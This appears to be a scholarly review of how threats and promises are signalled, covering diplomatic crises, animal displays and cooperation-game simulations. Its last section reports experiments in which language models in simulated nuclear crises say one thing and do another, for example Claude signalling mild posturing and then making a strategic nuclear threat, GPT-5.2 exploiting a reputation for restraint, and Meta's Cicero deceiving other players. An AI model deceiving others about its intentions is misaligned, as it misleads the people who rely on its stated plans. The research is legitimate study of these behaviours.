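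Trager uses this exchange to show that a mild private statement can change a rival's assessment. The German ambassador's papers describe the Tsar as openly disturbed for days. The Russian diplomat Kartsov wrote that Russia gave up the idea of declaring war on Austria because the German chancellor Otto von Bismarck had warned that Germany would not permit a "death-blow" to Austria. Bismarck thought the reply had created a new situation between Germany and Russia.

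The usual explanations for credible threats don't fit this case well. The German public knew nothing of the reply, so no leader had staked a reputation at home. Germany had spent nothing on forces. Its words were also too vague for anyone to accuse it of bluffing if it later stayed neutral. Trager argues that the reply was credible because it might have provoked Russia into looking for other allies or preparing for war, a risk Germany would have had no reason to take if it didn't care about Austria's fate.

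This is good evidence that the Russians updated their beliefs, but weaker evidence that the reply prevented a war, which Russia might have avoided for other reasons. Trager also chose the case to introduce his theory, so it shows that private words can work, but not how often they do.

### Soviet signals over Berlin

In *The Credibility of Public and Private Signals*, Katagiri and Min (2018) tried to measure how much different kinds of signal influenced a government during the Berlin crisis of 1958 to 1963. In those years the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, repeatedly threatened Western access to West Berlin. In November 1958 he publicly gave the Western powers six months to withdraw, but he dropped the ultimatum by the following May. He issued another in June 1961, and East Germany began to build the Berlin Wall in August.

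If audience costs make public threats credible, public statements should have influenced the White House at least as much as military actions did, and private statements should have influenced it least. Katagiri and Min instead expected public statements to have the least influence. They argued that officials have a lot to read on many issues. Of 172 meetings of the American National Security Council between 1958 and November 1963, only 13 explicitly discussed Germany or Berlin. Military actions stand out, and a private message can be written for one reader, but public statements are numerous and address several audiences at once.

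They collected more than 18,000 documents, including State Department cables that reported private conversations with Soviet officials, translations of Soviet and East German broadcasts and press releases, and internal White House papers. To identify actions, they searched *New York Times* headlines and abstracts and found 91 hostile events. In 81 of these, military convoys or transports were stopped or detained. The rest were seven nuclear or missile tests, a blockade, the shooting down of a plane and the building of the Berlin Wall.

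They then divided the documents into 300-word passages, coded a sample by hand, and trained a statistical model to recognise passages that expressed or described a Soviet willingness to use force over Berlin. Both explicit threats to close the access routes and vaguer warnings in hostile language counted. This gave them weekly measures of what the Soviets were communicating in public and in private, and of how resolute the White House thought the Soviets were.

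Actions had the largest effect on the White House's assessments, and statements had little effect by comparison. Private statements had more effect than public ones and were more consistent with one another.

The result counts against the view that public threats are always more credible than private ones, but it is a weaker test of Fearon's theory than it appears, because Fearon expected audience costs to be larger in democracies and the sender here was the Soviet Union. The private messages also reached Washington through American diplomats who chose what to report, so some of the clarity that Katagiri and Min attribute to private talk may come from a good ambassador's reporting. And White House officials could repeat the language of a cable without changing their minds about Soviet intentions.

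Actions can also be misread. During the Middle East war of October 1973, the United States put its forces on high alert worldwide to show resolve. Many Soviet leaders concluded that President Nixon was trying to distract Americans from the Watergate scandal. Katagiri and Min say the two governments settled the matter through private communication.

### Encouragement from abroad

In a civil war, a government and its opponents may try to judge what a third party will do, as well as each other. *Cheap Signals with Costly Consequences* (Thyne, 2006) studied how signals from other states affect the outbreak of civil war, and found that cheap signals could upset bargains that costly signals did not.

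An invented example shows why this might happen. Suppose a government and an opposition group are bargaining over something worth 100, and a war would leave each side 10 worse off. The opposition would win 30 per cent of the time on its own and 60 per cent of the time with foreign weapons. If a foreign state openly delivers the weapons, both sides know the new odds. The opposition will accept anything above 50 and the government will give up anything below 70, so they can still settle.

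Suppose the foreign state only makes encouraging speeches. The opposition thinks there is an 80 per cent chance that weapons will follow, while the government expects none. The opposition then puts its chance of winning at 0.8 × 60 + 0.2 × 30 = 54 per cent and will not accept less than 44. The government still puts the opposition's chance at 30 per cent and will not give up more than 40. The talks can fail without either side being foolish, because the two sides interpret the same speeches differently.

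A costly signal can therefore keep the peace by giving both sides the same information, even when it strengthens the opposition. But foreign governments choose when to encourage an opposition. If they tend to criticise governments already in trouble, hostile statements will often come before civil wars that would have happened anyway.

### China's warnings over Korea

By late September 1950, United Nations forces under American command had driven the North Korean army back towards the 38th parallel, the line between the two Koreas. American leaders had to decide whether to stop there or go on and unite the country. On 3 October China's premier, Zhou Enlai, warned them through the Indian ambassador that China would intervene if American troops crossed the parallel.

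The Americans decided that the risk of Chinese intervention in Korea was negligible. Slantchev describes the evidence they had. China had published propaganda in its own press and sent somewhat contradictory messages through a diplomatic channel that the Americans were known to distrust. It had made no direct statement to the United Nations. At one point it indicated that South Korean troops could cross the 38th parallel as long as American troops did not. It had not prepared Beijing for air raids or mobilised its economy. It also had not intervened right after the American landing at Inchon in September, when doing so would have made the most military sense.

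Even in late November, the American command in the Far East estimated that it faced at most about 70,000 Chinese "volunteers", against 440,000 UN troops. China had moved more than 300,000 soldiers into North Korea. They marched along mountain roads and hid by day. If a unit had to move in daylight, every man had to stand still when an aircraft appeared, and officers could shoot anyone who disobeyed. On 24 November the UN commander, General Douglas MacArthur, launched what he expected to be the final offensive, and a huge Chinese counterattack defeated it.

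The standard theory of costly signals explains the American mistake quite well. A state that meant to fight should have been willing to prove it, and China had done nothing that a bluffer would have been unwilling to do. How much the Americans should have inferred from this depends on how often a determined state hides its preparations. Suppose they started out thinking there was a 30 per cent chance that China would fight, and that a determined China would mobilise openly nine times in ten. Seeing no mobilisation should then have lowered their estimate to about 4 per cent. If they had thought a determined China would hide its army half the time, the estimate should have fallen only to about 18 per cent.

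The theory doesn't explain why China hid its army. This puzzled Thomas Schelling, because an early and conspicuous entry might have persuaded the UN command to stop short of the border. Slantchev explains it as the feint described earlier, in which a strong side gives up some bargaining power to keep the advantage of surprise. American aircraft could have destroyed the Chinese columns if they had found them, and the United States might have sent a larger force if it had known what it faced.

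Slantchev's account fits China's concealment of its army and its softened demand over South Korean troops, but it fits the warnings less well. A government that cared only about surprise would have kept quiet, so China presumably still hoped to deter the Americans without exposing its army. Slantchev developed his model with this episode in mind, so the fit is not an independent test of it.

Historians have offered simpler explanations. One is that the Chinese threat was credible and American leaders wrongly dismissed it. Another is that China wanted a war, in which case the secrecy needs no special explanation. Slantchev rejects both. Katagiri and Min's point about noise also applies, since mixed messages sent through a distrusted channel are easy to ignore even when the sender means them.

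### The dispute over audience costs

If China had issued its demand publicly, audience costs might have led the Americans to take it more seriously. But historians have had trouble finding crises in which audience costs mattered.

Snyder and Borghard (2011), in *The Cost of Empty Threats*, argue that the public rarely punishes leaders for backing down from a threat. Leaders generally avoid unambiguous threats to keep their options open. Voters care more about whether a policy is good than whether it matches what the leader said earlier, and they may want the country to stand firm whether or not the leader has made a threat. Trachtenberg (2012), in *Audience Costs*, examined about a dozen great-power crises and found little evidence that the prospect of such punishment played an important part in any of them.

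One reply draws on survey experiments. In *Domestic Audience Costs in International Relations* (2007), Tomz asked Americans to judge a president in an imaginary crisis. They disapproved more of a president who threatened force and then backed down than of one who stayed out. This is good evidence that a penalty can exist. But the story in the survey made the threat perfectly clear, and Snyder and Borghard argue that real leaders seldom make such threats.

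Another reply, from the political scientist Kenneth Schultz in 2001, is that historians should not expect to see many leaders punished. A leader who would be punished severely for backing down will avoid making a threat he might have to abandon. In the fishing dispute, when the penalty for backing down is above 2, the holder always yields and nobody is ever punished. Someone studying the record would find no punished leaders, even though the fear of punishment had determined every outcome.

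This answers critics who look only for leaders who were punished. It is less effective against Trachtenberg, who also looked at whether governments understood that a public commitment had made it hard for their opponent to back down. If audience costs work as Fearon says, the rival gives way because it believes this, and its own papers should show some trace of that belief. The lack of such traces is a problem for the theory, at least as an explanation of the best-known crises. Publics probably do sometimes punish empty threats, but governments seldom seem to rely on this when they judge a rival's resolve.

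### Disputes that never become crises

Lists of crises leave out many of the disputes in which signals worked best. Suppose that in 100 disputes one state quietly warns another. In 60 of them the rival believes the warning and drops the matter, so no crisis occurs. In the other 40 the rival doubts the warning, the first state mobilises its army, and the rival gives way in 10. A researcher with a list of only the 40 crises would conclude that signals succeed a quarter of the time, when they succeeded in 70 of the 100 disputes. The researcher would also conclude that quiet warnings never work and that mobilising an army usually fails.

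Missing disputes can also make threats look more effective than they are. If a state makes an idle threat and drops the matter when its rival ignores it, that dispute may not make the list either. So a researcher can't correct for missing disputes simply by assuming that signals work better than the record suggests.

The eBay study largely avoids this problem because it includes items that received no offers and items that never sold, though it covers only sellers who chose to invite offers. Katagiri and Min include quiet periods as well as tense ones in their weekly data, but they chose the Berlin crisis partly because it was so serious. The Korean case is famous because the warnings failed. Germany may have helped to prevent a war between Russia and Austria in 1876. Because that war never happened, it appears on no list of wars, and Trager could find the case only by reading what the diplomats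 wrote.

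## Evolved threat signals: animal contests and simulated populations

Unlike a foreign ministry issuing a warning, a mantis shrimp that spreads its claws at an intruder presumably has not thought about how its rival will read the signal. Animals inherit rules about when to display and how to respond to a display, and the rules that lead to more offspring become more common, so threat signals can evolve without any animal intending or understanding them.

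A display keeps its meaning only while both the animals that send it and the rivals that heed it benefit. If weak animals gain by displaying strength, more and more of them will do so, until rivals that ignore the display do better than rivals that heed it. Biologists look for rules that are *evolutionarily stable*, meaning that no rare alternative does better once almost every animal follows the rule.

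Some signals of strength are hard to fake, such as a red deer's roar, which reliably indicates his size. Displays of intent or motivation are more puzzling, because any animal can perform them. According to the review *Game theory in biology*, the first theorists to apply game theory to contests concluded that such displays could not be stable, since a poorly motivated animal could copy a highly motivated one. Free threats in the fishing-ground example fail for the same reason.

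### A free display that is dangerous to fake

In 1985 the biologist Magnus Enquist showed that a display can be honest even if it takes no effort to make. *When honesty and cheating pay off* (Számadó, 2017) describes Enquist's model. Two animals want something they cannot divide. Each is strong or weak and knows only its own strength. They display at the same moment, each choosing A or B, and neither display takes any effort. Then each animal flees, attacks at once, or waits and attacks only if the other stays.

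Under Enquist's honest rule, a strong animal shows signal A. It attacks if its opponent also shows A, and gives its opponent time to leave if the opponent shows B. A weak animal shows B, then gives up if its opponent shows A and attacks if its opponent shows B.

In an invented example of why weak animals don't cheat, the prize is worth 4 and half of all animals are strong. Two animals of equal strength each win half their fights, and each fight reduces both animals' payoffs by 1, so the average payoff is ½ × 4 − 1 = 1. A strong animal always beats a weak one, but the fight reduces the strong animal's payoff by 0.5 and the weak one's by 5.

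| A weak animal that | Meets a strong one | Meets a weak one | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Shows weakness** | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| **Shows strength** | −5 | 4 | −0.5 |

The bluffer takes the whole prize from other weak animals, but strong animals attack it before it can get away. If $V$ is the value of the prize, $C$ the cost of a fight between equals and $D$ the cost to a weak animal of an attack by a strong one, honesty pays when

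$$D - C > \tfrac{1}{2}V$$

This assumes that strong and weak animals are equally common. With the figures above, bluffing would become worthwhile if fewer than three in eight animals were strong, because a bluffer would meet strong opponents less often.

Strong animals attack because fighting an equal is worth 1 to them and leaving is worth 0, not because they want to punish liars. If the loss from fighting an equal exceeded half the prize's value, strong animals would do worse by attacking than by leaving, and nothing would stop the bluffers. The tough holders in the fishing dispute also struck first for their own benefit, which made free threats believable in much the same way.

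Some bluffing can also persist in the model. Suppose that an attack by a strong animal lowers a weak one's payoff by 2.5 instead of 5, and that two bluffers who meet will fight. A lone bluffer now averages 0.75, more than the 0.5 it would get by being honest, so bluffing spreads. Bluffers then meet each other more often and find fewer animals to scare away. Bluffing stops spreading when a quarter of weak animals bluff. At that point, honest and bluffing weak animals both average 0.375, less than the 0.5 they averaged when all were honest. Biologists call this *frequency-dependent selection*, because how well a rule does depends on how common it is.

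### Who can afford a costly display

Hurd (1997), in *Is Signalling of Fighting Ability Costlier for Weaker Individuals?*, added a cost to one of the displays in a version of Enquist's model and found that the costly display came to signal weakness. Many biologists would have expected an honest display of strength to be costly, and too costly for weak animals to use.

With the same invented figures, a strong animal that shows its strength gets 1 against strong opponents and 4 against weak ones, which leave, so it averages 2.5. Hurd compares this with a "Trojan" rule, under which a strong animal shows weakness and then attacks. It still gets 1 against strong opponents, but weak ones now stay and fight. Fighting them reduces its payoff by 0.5, so it gets 3.5 against them and averages 2.25. Showing its strength gains it only 0.25 on average, because it would have beaten the weak opponents anyway.

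A weak animal has more to lose than a strong one from sending the wrong message. It averages 0.5 if others know it is weak and −0.5 if they think it is strong. If using display A lowers an animal's score by more than 0.25, strong animals will stop using it. The population can still settle on the opposite convention, in which weak animals use display A and strong animals use the display that carries no penalty. With these figures, weak animals will accept a penalty of up to 0.5, beyond which the contest is not worth entering. If the penalty is below 0.25, either display can signal either strength or weakness.

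Hurd notes that the odd convention would break down if animals had a third display that was free, because the costly one would fall out of use. His main point still fits the finding that military exercises work poorly as signals for a state that is resolute only because fighting costs it little. Hurd's strong animals are resolute for the same reason alone, since both sides value the prize equally. His model covers contests in which both animals display at once, as birds with plumage badges do. He points out that in most models with costly signals, one animal signals and the other responds, which suits courtship better.

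The expectation that honest displays must burden the animal that makes them comes from the *handicap principle*, which the biologist Amotz Zahavi proposed in 1975 to explain ornaments such as the peacock's tail. He thought females could trust the tail because it endangers the male that carries it. *The Handicap Principle* (Penn and Számadó, 2019) traces how the idea won acceptance. In 1977 Zahavi added a second hypothesis, that males adjust their displays to their condition because the same display is a greater burden on a weak male. In 1990 Alan Grafen published a model in which honest signals evolve when low-quality males lose more fitness from each increase in the signal. He concluded that Zahavi had been right, and most biologists agreed.

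Penn and Számadó argue that Grafen's model, which is almost the same as Spence's model of the degree, supports only the second hypothesis. Signals stay honest in the model because a cheat would lose by sending them, and honest animals may lose little or nothing. Enquist's strong animals, for example, lose nothing by showing A. On this view, selection keeps the losses from honest displays as low as it can, whereas Zahavi thought that waste itself made a signal reliable.

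The logic of this criticism seems right, though the dispute is partly about how broadly to define "handicap". Many biologists use the word for any signal that harms cheats more than honest signalers, and the idea still holds in that sense. The criticism implies that biologists can learn very little about whether a display is honest by measuring how much energy it takes. They need to know what would happen to a weak animal that used it, and since honest animals don't cheat, the best way to find out is often to alter the display.

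Displays can also be large because they are useful in a fight. *The evolution of honest and dishonest signals of fighting ability* describes a model in which honest and dishonest signals both evolve to exaggerated sizes, but the honest ones grow larger because they also serve as weapons. Slantchev made a similar point about mobilised troops, which show resolve and can also fight.

### Song sparrows, mantis shrimps and paper wasps

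A male song sparrow defends a territory, and researchers can test his signals by playing a rival's song there and then presenting a stuffed male for him to attack. During such encounters males switch between songs, match the songs they hear, and sometimes sing very quietly. Of these, Számadó reports, only quiet song predicts whether the male will attack. Researchers have found the same in swamp sparrows and black-throated blue warblers. (Akçay and colleagues have since argued that matching is an honest threat too, but an earlier and milder one.)

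Quiet song fits Enquist's model well. It takes almost no effort, so effort cannot be what keeps it honest. But rivals respond to it with aggression, which makes it risky for a male unwilling to fight. Akçay and colleagues found that some less aggressive males consistently overuse threats and some aggressive males underuse them, so a rival that hears little quiet song cannot safely assume that the singer will back off.

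Mantis shrimps provide the standard example of a bluff. They defend the cavities they live in with powerful claws. A shrimp that has just moulted has a soft shell, and for a few days it can't strike properly or withstand a blow. The biologists Eldridge Adams and Roy Caldwell studied contests between newly moulted residents and intruders. The residents threatened intruders even though they couldn't fight, and this deterred some that could easily have evicted them.

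Intruders may still be right to heed the threat. Suppose an intruder gains 4 by evicting a soft resident and loses 2 by attacking a hard one. Attacking pays off on average only if more than a third of the residents that threaten are soft. The holder of the fishing ground faced the same threshold. The bluff can persist as long as moulting is brief and most animals that threaten have hard shells.

In a later model, Adams and Mesterton-Gibbons found that the strongest and weakest animals should threaten, while those in between stay quiet. A very weak animal risks serious injury if its threat fails, but it has the most to gain from a successful one because it has no other way to win. An observer who assumed that threats rise steadily with strength would misread both the weakest and the strongest animals.

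Paper wasps signal with the black markings on their faces. In the American population that Elizabeth Tibbetts and James Dale studied, females whose markings were more broken up tended to be larger and more dominant. The markings use very little pigment, so any wasp could probably produce them. Tibbetts and Dale painted some wasps to alter the pattern, painted others without altering it, and staged contests between strangers. Winners were much more aggressive toward losers with altered patterns than toward losers with unaltered ones.

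This comes closer than either of the other two cases to directly testing whether cheating is punished. The paint changed the signal without changing the animal, and the false signal brought extra attacks. Later studies of the same species in Italy and Spain did not find that the markings predicted dominance there, so the signal may be local. If a badge's meaning depends on how rivals respond, it could well hold in one population but not in another.

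Other displays seem to give rivals no information about intent. *Communication By Agonistic Displays* reports a field study of skuas, large seabirds with several threat postures. If the postures conveyed what a bird was about to do, its opponent's response should have matched the bird's later behaviour. The pattern varied between samples, and the study found no consistent evidence that information had passed between the birds.

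### How a population comes to signal

Honest signalling would be stable once established, but this doesn't explain how it began. Biologists have used simulations to test whether it evolves, and for several years their results conflicted. In 2009 Szalai and Számadó simulated Enquist's game with eight rules and more than 10,000 combinations of costs and prizes. They found honest populations and populations with several kinds of bluffer. Helgesen and colleagues then allowed every possible rule, tested 12 combinations of costs and prizes, and found no lasting mixture of honest and bluffing animals.

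In a 2017 paper, Számadó tried to settle the disagreement with simulations. Each simulated animal is strong or weak for life and follows a rule that specifies one of two displays and one of three responses to each display. There are 18 possible rules for each strength, or 36 in all. He varied the payoffs, the costs and each population's starting rules, and any rule could appear later by mutation.

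Allowing all 36 rules made the least difference, and the starting population mattered much more. Honest signalling and mixtures with bluffers often evolved when the population began with the eight rules from 2009, but animals usually ended up ignoring displays when it began with a random assortment. With the costs and prizes that Helgesen and colleagues had used, signalling almost never evolved, whatever the starting point. In one range of costs, a small change in the payoffs, mainly in what animals get when they flee, turned populations from almost always containing bluffers to almost never containing them.

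Számadó argues that real signals probably develop from cues that were already informative, such as the first movement of an attack, and that they don't emerge from random behaviour. An animal that has raised its claws is more likely to strike than one that hasn't, so rivals would benefit from noticing the movement, which could later turn into a display.

This is plausible, but the simulations support it only in part. They start with eight rules that include the honest ones, so they show that signalling can survive and spread once it exists. Számadó also drew most of his cases from ranges where signalling had evolved in the earlier study, so the results can't show how often it should evolve in nature. They do show that a mixture of honest animals, overstaters and understaters, like that of the song sparrows, can last. Szalai and Számadó had found this combination among their six most common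 outcomes, though under the other payoffs only a slightly different version of it survived.

### Free promises in cooperation games

Recent simulations apply the same approach to promises. Song, Shen and Han (2025), in *Network reciprocity turns cheap talk into a force for cooperation*, study a donation game, in which each player can give up some payoff to raise the other's by a larger amount. After rescaling, each gets 1 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. A lone defector gets $1 + r$, and the cooperator it exploits gets $-r$. Before choosing, each player either promises to cooperate or stays silent. The players are simple programs that follow fixed rules, unlike language models, which can interpret each message afresh.

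A full rule specifies whether to promise and what to do if the other player promises or stays silent, so there are eight possible rules. The table shows the five that matter most.

| Rule | Sends | After a promise | After silence |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Unconditional cooperator** | Promise | Cooperates | Cooperates |
| **Conditional cooperator** | Promise | Cooperates | Defects |
| **False promiser** | Promise | Defects | Defects |
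| **Suspicious cooperator** | Nothing | Defects | Cooperates |
| **Unconditional defector** | Nothing | Defects | Defects |

The 2025 model leaves out the suspicious cooperator. Every rule except unconditional cooperation and unconditional defection has a small *reasoning cost*, which represents the effort of deliberating. Players copy the rules of players who earn more.

When any player can meet any other, promises do almost nothing to sustain cooperation. Defectors take over unless earnings influence players so little that they copy one another nearly at random. If each player instead occupies a square on a grid and deals only with its four neighbours, conditional cooperators can form clusters. Inside a cluster they earn 1 from each neighbour, minus a deduction for reasoning, and defectors at the edge get nothing from them, so the cluster grows. Unconditional cooperators then spread through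 the cluster because they earn the same benefits without the deduction. But they cooperate with everyone, so defectors can invade them. The cycle then repeats indefinitely, which allows cooperation to survive.

A moderate reasoning cost helps cooperation because it penalizes lying. With $r$ at 0.2, false promisers take over if the reasoning cost is zero. When it is between about 0.16 and 0.26, they die out and both kinds of cooperator survive alongside defectors. Above that range, the cost is too high for conditional cooperators as well, and defectors win.

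Song, Ogbo and colleagues (2026), in *Complete strategy spaces reveal hidden pathways to cooperation*, put all eight rules on the grid. High cooperation lasts until $r$ reaches about 0.3, compared with 0.15 in the same simulation with only four rules. The effect of the reasoning cost on cooperation also becomes less simple. At an $r$ of 0.2, cooperation is fairly high when the reasoning cost is 0.02, drops at 0.1, where false promisers thrive in what the paper calls a "valley of deception", and recovers at 0.18.

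The suspicious cooperator never promises, exploits players who do, and cooperates with players who are silent. When the temptation to defect is weak, it replaces unconditional cooperators, and silent defectors then replace it. Song and colleagues call it a catalyst for cooperation because it helps to drive a cycle in which cooperators keep regaining ground from defectors. However, *Exploration enhances cooperation in the multi-agent communication system* (Song, Shen and colleagues, 2026) describes the same rule as a parasite that eventually brings down cooperative clusters. The two descriptions are compatible, since the rule both prolongs cooperation and helps to end it, but "catalyst" overstates how much it helps.

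When reasoning takes very little effort, two even stranger rules can survive together. Players following one rule promise and cooperate only with silent players, while those following the other stay silent and cooperate only with players who promise. Each type therefore defects against its own kind and cooperates with the other. As with Hurd's displays, the meaning of a message depends entirely on how others respond to it.

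The exploration paper examines what happens when players sometimes switch to a randomly chosen rule. On grids and two other networks in which players have about four neighbours each, cooperation was highest when this happened in about one update in a thousand. If switching was much rarer, a population of defectors could go a long time before a conditional cooperator appeared, while much more frequent switching broke up cooperative clusters before they could grow. Exploration barely helped when anyone could meet anyone, and it did harm on networks with a few very well-connected players, where cooperation was already nearly complete. It also could not rescue cooperation when the payoff penalty for reasoning was large or the temptation to defect was strong.

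### Why promises are a poor guide to threats

Messages serve different purposes in the two games, so free threats may not work among neighbours even though free promises do. In the donation game, a player gains $r$ by defecting whether its partner cooperates or defects, so knowing the partner's plan never changes its best move in that encounter. Conditional cooperators succeed only because their promises help them find each other and the grid keeps them together.

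In the dispute over the fishing ground, a player's best move does depend on what the other side plans to do. The conditional cooperator's rule also becomes harmful to the player using it. Refusing to cooperate with a defector leaves a player better off by $r$, but refusing to concede to a fighter leaves it worse off by 2, because it gets −2 from the clash instead of 0. The players in these simulations are also all equally strong, whereas Enquist's animals display because their rivals can't see how strong they are.

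Heller and Mohlin (2018), in *Observations on Cooperation*, show how sensitive such results are to the payoffs, even among cooperation games. They study a prisoner's dilemma in which each player sees a few of its partner's past actions and a few players follow fixed rules. If defecting gains more against a defector than against a cooperator, players can sustain cooperation by cooperating when they see no past defections and defecting when they see two or more. If defecting gains more against a cooperator, the only stable outcome is for everyone to defect. Partners then have less reason to defect against a player they expect to defect, so a record of defection helps that player. The donation game falls between these cases because the two gains are equal.

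A contest over a prize resembles the second case, because fighting is worthwhile only against a rival that concedes. A reputation for fighting should therefore make rivals give way. Heller and Mohlin's proof doesn't extend to Chicken, and people don't always follow the incentive. In Duffy and Feltovich's experiment, players conceded more often when one of them could see what the other had done before. But selection under these payoffs would probably favour animals with a record of fighting.

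## Experiments with language-model agents

A language model, the kind of program behind a chatbot, can take part in a dispute if an experimenter describes the rules in words and asks it to choose a move. Researchers can also ask each model for a private assessment of its rival and a public statement of what it will do, which gives them a fuller record than they can get from diplomats or song sparrows. A bluff and a sincere threat that its maker later abandoned can look the same from the outside, but the private assessment should make them easier to tell apart.

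But the private text doesn't prove motive. A model writes it because the experimenter asked for it, and it may not describe what produced the choice. In *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs*, Chupilkin (2026) told models to return an action, a message and their reasoning, in that order, so a model that filled in the fields as listed wrote its reasoning after choosing its action. Chupilkin treats the reasoning as a record of what each model presented as relevant, and it doesn't seem to support a stronger interpretation.

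The best-known early system is Cicero, which Meta presented in 2022. It combined a language model with strategic reasoning to play Diplomacy, a board game in which players negotiate and then reveal their moves simultaneously. Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, finds its negotiation impressive but notes a troubling tendency to deceive. More recent experiments mostly use general-purpose models. The agents' messages in these experiments are cheap talk because, unlike the programs in DiGiovanni's model, the agents cannot make binding commitments or read each other's code.

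### Words and deeds in a simulated nuclear crisis

Payne had OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash lead rival nuclear-armed states through 21 simulated crises. Each pair of models met six times, and each model also played one game against a copy of itself.

On every turn, each model assessed the situation and forecast its rival's next move. It then chose an action and a public signal of what it would do, and the two did not have to match. The options ran from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. The models saw only verbal descriptions of the options, but Payne scored them on a scale from −95 to 1,000. Nuclear posturing begins at 125, the use of tactical nuclear weapons at 450 and threats of a strategic nuclear strike at 850.

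The models' actions matched their signals about 70 per cent of the time overall. Claude and GPT-5.2 did what they had signalled in 72 to 75 per cent of cases, and Gemini in only half. Claude's consistency depended heavily on how far it escalated.

| Level of Claude's action | Matched its signal | Milder than its signal | More aggressive than its signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Below 200** | 84% | 13% | 3% |
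| **200 to 500** | 27% | 3% | 70% |
| **Above 500** | 40% | 0% | 60% |

In one game, Claude signalled nuclear posturing at 175 and then chose a strategic nuclear threat at 850. Payne thinks Claude built trust when little was at stake and exploited it when the stakes were higher. Its rivals still judged its recent signals highly credible 51 per cent of the time and not credible only 8 per cent of the time, although their record of past turns showed the gaps between its signals and its actions. Payne concludes that they failed to adapt.

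The table doesn't quite establish this, because it sorts turns by what Claude did, while a rival needs to know how often a mild signal comes before an aggressive action. Suppose that in 100 turns, 80 of Claude's actions were mild (below 200) and the other 20 were between 200 and 500. Suppose also that all 80 mild actions followed mild signals, as did the 14 stronger actions that exceeded their signals. A mild signal would then come before a mild action 80 times in 94, or 85 per cent of the time, and a rival could reasonably rate Claude as highly credible.

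Acting on that rating could still be a mistake, even if it is accurate, because it leaves out how much a rival would lose when the signal is misleading. Suppose a rival loses 1 point by preparing for a serious attack and 10 points by being caught unprepared. It should then prepare whenever the chance of an attack is above 10 per cent, and in this example the chance after a mild signal is 15 per cent.

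GPT-5.2 noticed that Claude went further than it had announced, but its written assessment attributed this to poor self-calibration. The explanation hardly matters for deciding how to respond, because a rival that exceeds its signals by mistake is as dangerous as one that does so on purpose. Despite noticing the gap, GPT-5.2 made forecasts that were too mild by an average of 43 points.

As Payne describes the procedure, each side committed to a signal and an action before seeing the other's. A signal therefore seems to have arrived too late to change the rival's action on the same turn, and could affect only its expectations about later turns. If so, the experiment is a better test of how models learn from past signals and actions than of how they respond to a warning.

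### A reputation for restraint

Nine of the 21 games had no deadline. GPT-5.2 played four of these against other models, and it usually signalled restraint, acted with restraint and lost. When the scenario set a deadline, it won six of eight games. Its median peak of escalation was 175 without a deadline and 900 with one.

GPT-5.2's rivals had come to expect restraint from it. In a game against Gemini about the survival of a regime, GPT-5.2 signalled an escalation level of 175 on turn 17 and acted at that level. On turn 18 it signalled 350 but acted at only 80. Gemini cited a pattern of empty threats and predicted that GPT-5.2 would make an all-out conventional effort on turn 19. GPT-5.2 instead chose a nuclear campaign, at level 725, and a random accident in the simulation turned it into all-out nuclear war.

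Payne describes this as GPT-5.2 exploiting its reputation, though he leaves open whether this was intentional. GPT-5.2's final signal was honest, since it signalled 725 and chose 725, but the earlier turns had misled Gemini.

Those turns were weaker evidence than they looked. If a player that plans to strike at the deadline and a player that will never strike both hold back until the last moment, a rival can't use their restraint to tell which one it faces, however many quiet turns go by. A losing player with one turn left also has much less to lose by escalating than it had ten turns earlier. DiGiovanni's doubt about learning from less serious disputes applies here within a single game.

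Claude made a similar mistake on turn 11 of a 12-turn game, when it was close to total victory. GPT-5.2 had not carried out an earlier nuclear threat, and Claude interpreted this as a sign that GPT-5.2's resolve was cracking. Claude expected a nuclear demonstration, but GPT-5.2 made a strategic nuclear threat and won outright.

It is hard to say how much of this was due to the deadlines. Payne wrote them into particular scenarios, such as fear of a first strike, while the games without deadlines concerned matters such as alliances and the rise of a new power, so some of GPT-5.2's reversal may be a response to the scenarios. Chupilkin ran a cleaner test in a much simpler game, changing only whether the models knew that play would last exactly ten periods. When they knew, the share of games ending in war rose from 65 to 100 per cent. This is good evidence that a known end can change what models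 do, but 60 of those 80 wars began in the first period, so the test doesn't reproduce the quiet build-up and late strike.

Accidents also complicate the comparison of signals with actions. They occurred in 86 per cent of Payne's games, and only the side that suffered one knew that its action was unintended. Payne's account of turn 19 lists GPT-5.2's action as 1,000, the level after the accident. If his tables count actions in the same way, accidents caused some of the gaps between signals and actions. GPT-5.2's record also comes from only 12 games against other models, and newer models have since superseded all three models tested.

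### Threats against rivals that never concede

Payne found 268 nuclear-level actions for which he could see the rival's next move. The rival de-escalated after 25 per cent of them, and after 18 per cent of those that reached the level of tactical nuclear use. He concludes that nuclear threats rarely deterred the rival.

That may be right, but the figure needs to be compared with the rate of de-escalation after conventional moves. Nuclear moves were fairly effective if that rate was 10 per cent, but made matters worse if it was 40 per cent. The 268 cases also include both threats and attacks, and the rivals that didn't de-escalate include any that held steady.

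No model made a concession at any point in the tournament, although the list of actions included eight ways to give ground, from a minimal concession to complete surrender. The mildest action any model took was to return to the starting line, which accounted for 7 per cent of choices. Threats can achieve little against rivals that never concede, just as they fail against a holder of the fishing ground that always resists.

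Payne suggests that the models may be this stubborn because training made escalation easier to learn than capitulation, or because they treat any concession as ruinous to their reputation. The instructions may also have contributed. In one scenario, the aggressor was told that its opportunity might not come again, and one leader was described as unpredictable. When Claude and Gemini played that leader, both wrote that unpredictability was a strategic asset. Someone reading their private text could easily mistake repeated instructions for the models' own plans.

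In games between copies of the same model, believing a rival's signals did not by itself prevent escalation. Two copies of Claude rated each other highly credible, as did two copies of GPT-5.2. The Claude game reached nuclear use by turn 4 and ended by turn 7, while the GPT-5.2 game lasted 40 turns without going beyond nuclear posturing. Each pair played only one game, but the difference is plausible, because a nervous player who believes its rival's signals has reason to wait if they indicate restraint and to strike first if they indicate aggression.

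### Peace before anyone had read a message

Chupilkin's results seem at first much more favorable to talk. Two copies of the same model repeatedly chose between attacking and doing nothing, and the game ended as soon as either attacked. The best outcome for each was attacking a peaceful rival, followed by mutual peace, mutual attack, and being attacked while peaceful. Chupilkin calls this a security dilemma, but in a single round it is a prisoner's dilemma. The models did not know that the game would stop after ten periods.

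He ran 20 games with each of four models in each condition. Allowing public messages cut the share of games that ended in war from 65 to 42.5 per cent, which he attributes to signalling and reciprocity. In one example from the logs, GPT-5 proposed that each side announce any attack one period in advance, so that neither had to fear a surprise.

The timing of the wars makes this explanation hard to accept. A model could read its rival's messages only from the second period onwards, and almost all the wars had started by then.

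| | No messages | Messages |
|---|---|---|
| **War in the first period** | 51 | 33 |
| **War later** | 1 | 1 |
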